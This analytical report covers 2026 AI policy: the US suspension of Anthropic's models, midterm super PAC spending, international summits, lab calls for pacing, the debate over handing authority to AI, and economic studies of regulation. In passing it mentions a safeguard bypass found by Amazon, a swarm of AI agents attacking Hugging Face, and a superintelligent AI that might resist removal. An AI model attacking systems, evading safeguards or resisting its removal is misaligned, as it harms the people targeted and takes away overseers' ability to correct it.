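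The government's letter arrived at 5.21 on Friday afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those working in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone by about ten o'clock that night.

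The two sides disagree about why officials imposed the controls. According to Sacks, as reported by Tom's Hardware, officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" after he refused. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system normally ask.

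Anthropic's later tests support its view of the technical danger. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic has an obvious interest in reporting this, and outsiders have only Anthropic's data because the government never published its letter or the evidence behind it.

Some people suspected that the directive came from a grudge, because earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Mythos, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Just Security's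 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains the probable legal basis, a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. Officials often use that power to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but they had never used it so broadly.

The grudge is an incomplete explanation. Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI, which had good relations with the administration, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. Fortune (2026) noted that the limits were presented as voluntary.

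Both restrictions were short. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the two weeks were spent making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, after government testing. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted".

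That denial is hard to reconcile with another official's statement to Axios in June that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration before release. Requiring approval before release is one of the strongest controls a government has, and the administration was using it without a law, a published standard or a right of appeal. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* concluded that the accelerationists had brought the result on themselves.

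Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that opponents of a careful review process were choosing "indiscriminate and panicked" regulation later. The improvisation in June seems to fit that warning, but cancelling the signing ceremony probably didn't cause it. The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, so even if Trump had signed it on 21 May as planned, they would have had until 20 July, more than five weeks after the Fable directive. A longer habit of refusing to write rules may have caused the improvisation instead.

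The episode also bears on the claim that nobody can control AI. Because of one letter, a model used by hundreds of millions of people went offline in under five hours. The letter worked because Anthropic obeyed the law and ran the model on computers it controlled, whereas a developer doesn't control the copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

The administration kept improvising over the summer. An official told CBS News that the plan for sharing models before release was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But in August, Tucker's (2026) article on secret safety measures, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that members of Congress were calling the administration's approach "ad-hoc". Another draft order, for a body through which the leading AI companies would regulate themselves, also stalled, according to The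 Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

### A task force and three bills

On 4 October, three weeks after calling fears about AI a hoax, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. By then a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a researcher's resignation had drawn enormous attention, and the midterm elections were a month away. Any of these could explain the announcement better than a change in Trump's views on regulation. In November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

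Congress has moved further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the lightest, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

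None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Congress had been considering a ban on state rules with no federal rules to replace them, so it has moved to considering federal rules that let states go further. None of the bills is law yet, and each would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none.

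### What the super PACs bought

Most of the AI money in the midterms came from two networks of super PACs, which cannot legally coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules that override state ones, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman is another large donor. Public First, the main network on the safety side, has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei himself gave Public First $1 million (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

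Both copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that spent heavily in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted strict rules for its industry and reward those who didn't. Andreessen's firm also helps fund Fairshake. Fairshake's results are only weak direct evidence about AI policy, but they are a good test of the method because it spent about twice as much as all the AI groups together.

These are some of the largest bets in races where the outcome was in doubt:

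| Whose money | Race | Amount and aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency groups | Ohio, Senate | $64 million to stop Sherrod Brown | Brown won |
| Cryptocurrency groups | Nebraska, Senate | Almost $13.5 million to stop Dan Osborn | Osborn lost |
| Cryptocurrency groups | Illinois, Senate primary | $10.3 million to stop Juliana Stratton | Stratton won |
| Leading the Future | South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
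| Leading the Future | New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million to stop Alex Bores | Bores lost |
| Public First | New York 12th District, Democratic primary | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |

The cryptocurrency figures come from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), and the AI figures come from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Fairshake lost three of four competitive general elections. The cryptocurrency groups did better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent backed winners.

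A Fairshake spokesman nevertheless claimed a success rate of about 92%, with winners in 86 of 93 races. By White's own count, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races, for a total of 84 out of 92, or 91%. If Fairshake had no influence, backed the same 74 favourites and chose by coin toss in the other 18 races, it would expect to win 83, or 90%.

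The share of money that went to losers can also mislead. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million backed losing candidates, but much of that went into Ohio, so one close race there largely determines the figure. A defeat also doesn't prove that the money had no effect, because it may have narrowed the loss.

Published totals differ because they cover different things. White's total of $250 million covers cryptocurrency and AI groups together, and roughly matches her $170 million for all cryptocurrency groups plus Stan's $79 million for both sides of the AI dispute. Sledge's $50.7 million is lower because it includes only the two main AI networks and only the primaries. His total for the Bores race, from filings before the election, is $21.3 million, while Stan's two figures for it add up to about $23 million. In one article, White gives $64 million for Ohio and $58.6 million for three lost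 races that include Ohio. Both can be right only if the larger figure covers more committees or more of the campaign. A network's fundraising total also differs from its spending on races, because some of the money pays for staff and general advertising or remains unspent. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

The industry wanted to beat Alex Bores more than any other candidate because he had co-written the RAISE Act. In June he finished second to Micah Lasher. Industry money was therefore on the winning side of the year's most expensive AI contest, although the safety network spent nearly twice as much. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not choose an opponent of regulation. Lasher had other advantages, including a long association with Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman. Some of Leading the Future's advertisements made no argument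 about regulation and instead attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir.

After that race the AI networks became cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, which he attributes to public anger about data centres and jobs. Graham's opponent in South Carolina called her "Data Center Darline", and on election day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman had admitted in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

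The election results do not show that voters wanted oversight of frontier models. In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either side of the AI dispute lost, whether their support came from Public First or Leading the Future. People who voted against a data centre may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

### Arguments, access and events

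The arguments were most successful when one person could decide. Newsom's veto, the December order and the cancelled ceremony in May each depended on a single executive whom a few well-connected people could reach. When many legislators had to vote, the same arguments failed in the Senate and in the California and New York legislatures, which passed stronger bills than the governors wanted. The House vote for the moratorium is an exception, though at least one member who voted for it did not know what was in the bill. This pattern suggests that access explains much of the arguments' success. However, it comes from fewer than ten decisions, and governors and presidents also have their own reasons to worry about their state's or country's biggest industry.

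Officials also used only some of the arguments. They talked about innovation, China and the confusion of fifty different state laws. Any business lobby could have given these reasons before 2022, and politicians had used similar ones against rules for the internet. No official said that thermodynamics or the wisdom of markets makes control impossible. The newer movement's contribution was a hostile name for the other side, "doomers". The word appears in the explanation of why Trump cancelled the ceremony, and people in the White House may have found a voluntary review easier to dismiss once they thought of it as something doomers wanted.

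The clearest effect attributable to the arguments, achieved partly by telephone, is the loss of 60 days from a voluntary review. The arguments probably also helped make the California and New York laws less strict, although both governors had other reasons for preferring disclosure. They are not needed to explain the repeal of Biden's order, because Trump had promised it to his party.

The effect of campaign money is harder to judge because the money may work mainly through fear. White thinks much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from legislators' belief that it could end their careers. Bills that legislators never introduce for that reason don't appear in any record. If fear was holding Congress back on AI, the midterms should have weakened that fear, and the bills that members introduce and vote for in 2027 will be better evidence of the money's effect than any election win rate.

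Rivalry with China was an argument both against and for restricting AI models. In May it was Trump's reason for not reviewing models, and in June the fear that foreigners would misuse an American model was a reason to withdraw one. Sacks defended both decisions within about three weeks. His general view of regulation had presumably not changed, but Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

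## Whether the arguments changed what laboratories and governments treat as normal

An oversight norm can weaken without any change in the law. The signs are changes in what people say, what they do and what consequences they face for a breach. The arguments against control gained support in public statements from 2024 until the middle of 2026, but the actions of governments and laboratories changed much less.

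### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four large summits on AI since 2023.

| Place and date | Title | Main statement | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Ten countries and the European Union, without China |
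| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China |

"Safety" disappeared from the summits' title after the first meeting. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, sees the first hint of a new consensus in Seoul, where innovation was added to the agenda, and thinks it was firmly established in Paris. American accelerationists can't have caused all of this, because the Seoul summit was six months before Trump won his second election and nine months before Vance's speech in Paris. The hosts also had their own reasons. France wanted investment in its AI companies, and India wanted poorer countries to have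 access to the technology.

Signatures are a poor guide to what governments believed. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, but Vance had complained of too much regulation, while the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and dealt too little with national security. A year later both countries signed the declaration in New Delhi, although Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still sign because the declaration was voluntary and mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

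Some of the work begun at the Bletchley summit continued after the summits were renamed. Governments there commissioned an international scientific report on AI risks, and its second edition came out shortly before the New Delhi summit.

### Two institutes change their names

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks and would not address bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

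Both institutes went on testing frontier models. The main loss was in Britain, where the institute dropped bias, a central worry of the AI Ethics faction, from its list of concerns. The new names may have protected the testing, since a body with "safety" in its title would have been an easy target in Washington in 2025. But when a government has to avoid the word, it also signals to its officials and companies which concerns are out of favour.

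### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Britain has since become much bolder. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

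The second and third guardrails are disclosure and outside testing, the two lightest tools legislators have. Burnham did not propose requiring approval before release or limiting the pace of development.

Burnham had already promised in September to broker a global agreement, and *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) described him then as offering Britain as an honest broker. By November he could also cite a letter from the AI Security Institute. According to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), the letter warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

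The compact is still a proposal. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, but he didn't say what would happen to a company that refused. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the compact, and Trump had told foreign leaders that same month he opposed robust regulation. A text mild enough for him to sign might achieve no more than the New Delhi Declaration. The British budget is better evidence of a change, because it put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

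### What executives write

Pérez-Urbina, at the University of Cambridge, tried to measure how the people who run and fund AI companies write about technology. He defines a "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" as excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. He listed 19 executives and investors, found 32 suitable texts by them, and chose two texts by each of the seven who had written most on the subject. The 14 texts date from 2017 to 2024 or 2025 and include both of Marc Andreessen's 2023 essays.

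The method is a form of critical discourse analysis, which studies how the wording of a text reflects and supports power. Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences. For example, a sentence promising that technology will bring prosperity to all mankind counts both as a vision of utopia and as a claim that technology drives progress. He then counted the labels per thousand words, gave the more central ones double weight, and subtracted the points against the doctrine from the points for it:

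adherence = points for − points against

In his worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that present technology as the driver of progress, or three per thousand words. These count double, for 6 points. Four sentences that overvalue efficiency, or two per thousand words, add 2 points at single weight. If the text's replies to critics add 2 more and the points against the doctrine total 5, the score is 10 − 5 = 5.

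Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, went from slightly negative in 2020 to strongly positive in 2025. The most extreme scores in both directions came from late 2023 onwards, so the group was becoming more polarised as well as more enthusiastic. In thirteen of the texts, the author acknowledged some risk but then justified it or offered a solution that fitted the doctrine. Andreessen acknowledged no risk in his manifesto.

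The trend is weaker than it looks, because it rests on only two texts per author, often written for different purposes. Pichai's 2020 article explained why Google thought AI needed regulation, while his 2025 text was written for a summit about action. Sam Altman's second text scored far higher than the one he published two months earlier, but his philosophy probably didn't change that summer. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect the audience and the occasion.

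The scoring also blurs distinctions that matter for oversight. An author who gives a reasoned argument that a fear is mistaken is scored as supporting the doctrine just as much as one who changes the subject. Proposing a technical remedy counts double, so much of the work of AI safety researchers, such as plans to make models safer through better training, would count as support for techno-supremacy.

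A discourse analysis can show which ideas appear together and how writers deal with objections, but not whether readers believed those ideas or officials acted on them. Pérez-Urbina says that his study establishes no causal effect on society. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) makes the bolder claim that stories of catastrophe, acceleration and present harm each narrow the policies that governments consider, but its evidence is one text for each story. To test the claim, someone would have to compare what officials proposed before and after they encountered these ideas, or show the texts to randomly chosen readers and ask which rules they support.

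### Laboratory staff ask for a way to slow down

By July 2026 many of the people building AI were publicly asking for more control over it. Critics later cited *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from AI employees, as proof of a coordinated campaign, but its request was more limited than they implied. The signatories wanted Washington to work with other countries on technical methods and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI research. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 1,171 on the next, and later about 1,300. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

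The signatories said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Under that pressure, a norm needs more than private goodwill, because each laboratory must also believe that the others will hold back. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Even if many engineers privately want a slower pace, they have little effect until they learn that others want it too.

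Their employers went further on 12 September, after Amodei published his essay on pacing. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours. In March 2023, only one of Pérez-Urbina's 19 executives and investors, Elon Musk, had signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. A missing signature is weak evidence for Pérez-Urbina's view that the other 18 were at odds with the concern about safety. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a separate statement that May calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. By 2026 they had gone from warning that AI was dangerous to endorsing slower development.

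Altman also called Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside laboratories a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI said it would delay going public that year while it continued its safety work, and it shelved a model that had done badly in alignment tests. Anthropic went public in November. This gives the company many new owners who may care more about growth, though it doesn't contradict the company's promises.

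### What it costs to break a promise, or to make one

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and to be open about how they carried them out. In 2025, three of them released major models without the safety reports that people had come to expect. Google published no report for about three weeks after it first released Gemini 2.5 Pro, saying the release was experimental. OpenAI said it issued no report for GPT-4.1 because the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August, after researchers at rival laboratories had criticised the company.

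The companies made excuses, which they would not have needed if they no longer felt bound, so the norm still had some force, though not much. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its word, but none of the three companies paid a fine. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told the Associated Press that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes. California's 2025 law has since turned much of the norm into a legal duty backed by fines.

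Supporting restraint can also expose companies to lawsuits. On 18 September 2026, six days after the executives endorsed a slower pace, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions worth less. The subscribers want to represent paying customers across the country.

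*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers treat the July letter as an early stage of the alleged agreement. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The lawsuit therefore challenges only oversight that competitors arrange among themselves.

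American antitrust law punishes agreements between rivals, though several executives praising the same essay on one day may not amount to an agreement. Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one.

Whatever its merits, the lawsuit puts the laboratories in an awkward position. Their staff say that no company can realistically slow down alone, and the plaintiffs say that companies may not agree to slow down together without the government's permission. If both are right, only the government can make a slowdown possible, and in September the President was calling the danger a hoax. The lawsuit may also discourage executives from saying publicly what they would do if their rivals slowed down, and such statements are how each company would learn what to expect from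 the others.

### Whether people should hand decisions to AI

In November 2026, Mills reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will, and often should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

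The founders of effective accelerationism reach a similar conclusion because they have no preference about which kind of mind inherits the universe. Supporters of the view Axios describes reach it out of concern for people. They argue that if an AI has been shown to prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide leads to avoidable deaths. They give the example of self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

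The car example works because cars make millions of separate trips, so people can count the crashes and take a bad model off the road. Nobody can test a superintelligent ruler on a million societies to see how often it goes wrong, and it might resist being removed. The argument also requires a demonstration that the AI is safe, and the AI Security Institute's warning about the limits of safety methods means that this condition has not been met for more powerful systems.

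Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" in a post quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Amodei opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often desirable to let it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software by itself, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026).

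The distinction is useful, but some of his earlier remarks fall between the two categories. In February he had said that where lives or safety are at stake, people will "really want to turn it over" to AI. In his 2024 essay on AI's benefits, he considered an economy in which AI systems distribute resources, partly according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. He presented this as only one possibility, but distributing resources is much closer to governing than driving is. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address the earlier remarks.

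A better dividing line is whether people can take back control of the decision. A hospital could let an AI set every patient's dose and still oversee it, as long as doctors reviewed the results and could switch it off. If the hospital dismissed everyone who understood dosing, it would lose that oversight, even though the AI was only performing a task.

Rivals had already taken the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei. OpenAI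 does have a small team under Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) says the team studies how to restructure a free society so that individuals keep their rights and agency, but that posts on its blog do not represent the company's position.

All these executives evidently expect the public to punish anyone who appears to favour giving up control. This is strong evidence that their audience holds a norm against it, but only weak evidence of what the executives themselves intend. Ball calls the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus" and told Axios that it is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, some of whom think a handover would be bad. But he works for a competitor, and people are often wrong about what their colleagues believe, just as the landlords wrongly thought other landlords would turn away unmarried couples. An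 anonymous survey could measure what laboratory staff want and what they think their colleagues want.

### Party and safety in the polls

In 2025, support for oversight did not depend much on party. A Gallup survey that spring found that 80% of American adults, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Pew Research Center found later that year that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

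The parties differed more about who should be in charge. In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Trump was president by then, so the gap may reflect trust in his government more than views about AI. Gallup's question was easy to agree with, because almost everyone wants safety and data security. A question that named a particular bill and its sponsor might well divide people more.

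Both surveys came before the White House and the Pentagon began attacking effective altruism in September 2026. The Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity shows that worry was still widespread that month, but a single national figure can't show whether the parties' views were diverging. Pollsters would need to repeat the 2025 questions and compare the answers by party to find out.

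Politicians had not divided clearly along party lines either. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, told Axios in November that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents", and many of Trump's religious supporters would agree. But voters can divide later by following their leaders. In the late 1990s Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to questions about global warming, but their answers moved far apart over the next decade as politicians made it a party issue.

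## Whether regulation slows useful innovation

Most people Gallup surveyed in 2025 wanted AI safety rules even if the rules slowed AI development. Economists' estimates of how much rules slowed innovation in other industries range from a few per cent to more than half. Nearly all of these estimates are based on counts of new products, patents or investments, not on how much good those things did.

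Economists can estimate a law's effect on an industry by comparing how that industry changed with how a similar group not covered by the law changed, a method called difference-in-differences. A before-and-after comparison of the industry alone isn't enough, because other things change at the same time. Suppose European start-ups close 100 deals with investors per month before a European law and 90 per month after it, while American start-ups go from 100 to 120. European deals fell by 10%, but if they would otherwise have grown like the American ones, there would have been 120 of them, so the law reduced them by 25%. The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law, and if the law didn't affect the comparison group.

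### A privacy law and European start-ups

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, restricts what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared technology start-ups in the EU with those in the United States from 2014 to 2019. After the law took effect, European start-ups closed 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American ones. The gap was widest in the first six months, but part of it lasted into 2019.

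Deals by investors from outside the EU fell most, by 22.2%, compared with 15.8% for investors from other EU countries and 12.1% for investors from the start-up's own country. All three figures are smaller than the overall fall of 26.1%, which should lie somewhere between them. The three figures come from a separate paper by the same economists, so the exact percentages evidently depend on how one sets up the comparison.

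The main weakness of the comparison is that GDPR also affected the American group. It binds American start-ups that have European users, which would make the measured effect too small. Investors may also have moved money from Europe to America, which would make it too large. For example, if each region started with 100 deals and 10 moved from Europe to America, Europe would have 90 and America 110. The comparison would show a loss of 18%, although Europe had lost only 10% and the worldwide total had not changed.

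Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, added a comparison between industries that depend heavily on data and those that don't. A weak European economy would hurt both, so it is a less likely explanation for a gap between them. In the data-heavy European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the less data-dependent industries. This is better evidence that the law had an effect, but it concerns a small part of the market. In the data that Jia and colleagues used, deals with only foreign investors were about 1.3% of the total.

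Jia and colleagues see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, like the one in the race with China, so part of Europe's loss may have come from regulating alone.

### Apps that vanished and apps that never appeared

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2%. The economists estimate that consumers will eventually lose 32% of the value they get from apps.

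That estimate depends on how well developers can predict success. Users lose little from more expensive launches if developers know which apps will fail, because only those apps are deterred. But if nobody knows, halving the number of launches also halves the number of successful apps. The number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches, so developers were apparently poor at predicting success.

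Janßen and colleagues had no group of unaffected apps for comparison, because GDPR covers any app with European users, wherever its developer is. In a response, the University of Oxford (2022) offers another explanation for the disappearances. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and then carried out its first big purge of outdated apps in ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in one day in late March, almost two months before GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, much the same as before.

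The Oxford criticism badly weakens the claim about apps that disappeared, but it is a weaker objection to the claim about apps that were never launched. By late 2018 launches had also halved in Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. But launches began to fall before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating it, but in 2017 Apple had also started rejecting apps made from templates, which may account for some of the fall.

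Their survey of 650 German app developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. GDPR clearly kept some apps off the market, though it probably didn't remove a third of those in the store.

### What happens at the fiftieth employee

France offers a cleaner comparison, because many of its labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and a firm with 49 is otherwise much like a firm with 51. The larger firm must, for example, set up a works council and a health and safety committee.

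*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examines how French firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Firms usually respond to a bigger market by innovating more, as measured by patents. Those just below 50 employees responded much less, since growing would have brought them under extra laws that apply at 50. The economists estimate that these laws act like a tax of about 2.6% on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. After 30 years at the lower rate, the economy would be about 3% smaller than at the higher rate.

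*Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* (Aghion and colleagues, 2021) found that regulation reduced minor inventions but found no effect on radical ones, defined as the 10% of patents that later patents cite most. An improvement that takes a firm from 49 employees to 51 may not be worth the extra regulation, but one that takes it to 500 probably is.

The weak point is the step from these firms to the whole economy, because the dip below 50 employees is visible in the data but the 5.7% comes from a model. Labour rules are also very different from safety rules, and studies of how labour rules affect innovation conflict. Aghion and colleagues cite one study in which stronger job protection increased innovation in American states, and another in which it reduced radical innovation but not minor innovation. They also say that their results don't show regulation to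 be bad overall, because a society might value job security enough to accept less innovation.

### American drug approval after 1962

The oldest of these disputes is about requiring approval before release, the strictest form of regulation short of a ban. From 1938, American drug companies had to show that a new drug was safe, and they could sell it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. A 1962 law also made them prove that the drug worked, gave the FDA power over human trials, and ended automatic approval.

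Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, used data from the years before the law to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without it. Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021) reports Peltzman's 1973 estimate that the law cut the number from 41 a year to 16. Useless drugs had been only a small part of the market, so they could not account for most of the drop. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that Peltzman thought consumers saved about $100 million a year on drugs that didn't work and lost $350 million to $450 million from having fewer drugs, less information and less competition. He compared the net loss to a tax of 5% to 10% on prescriptions.

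Peltzman blamed the law for the whole gap between his prediction and what happened. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that other things could have caused part of it. Doctors had recently discovered that thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in babies, which might have made drug companies more cautious whatever the law required. Researchers may also have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s.

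Grabowski and colleagues compared America with Britain, which had the same science and had suffered more from thalidomide but did not require proof that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in America and about a third in Britain. In a fuller analysis, they found that the American law multiplied the cost of each new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total rise in cost.

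This effect is smaller than Peltzman's method implies but still very large, and the estimate is probably too low. Britain had introduced some safety reviews of its own in 1963, and British firms developed drugs with American buyers in mind, so tighter regulation would have affected the British figures too, and the comparison would have missed that part of the effect. The comparison's main weakness is that it has only two years of British data from before the law.

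These estimates leave out the disasters that the law prevented. Peltzman tried to include them, but Seidman calls that part of the analysis highly speculative, since nobody knows how many disasters there would have been. Both sides can cite thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA officer, kept it off the American market under the old law. But that law also let companies give unapproved drugs to patients as experiments with almost no supervision. About 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets this way, with no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Ten babies were born with deformities as a result.

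### Rules that speed innovation up or redirect it

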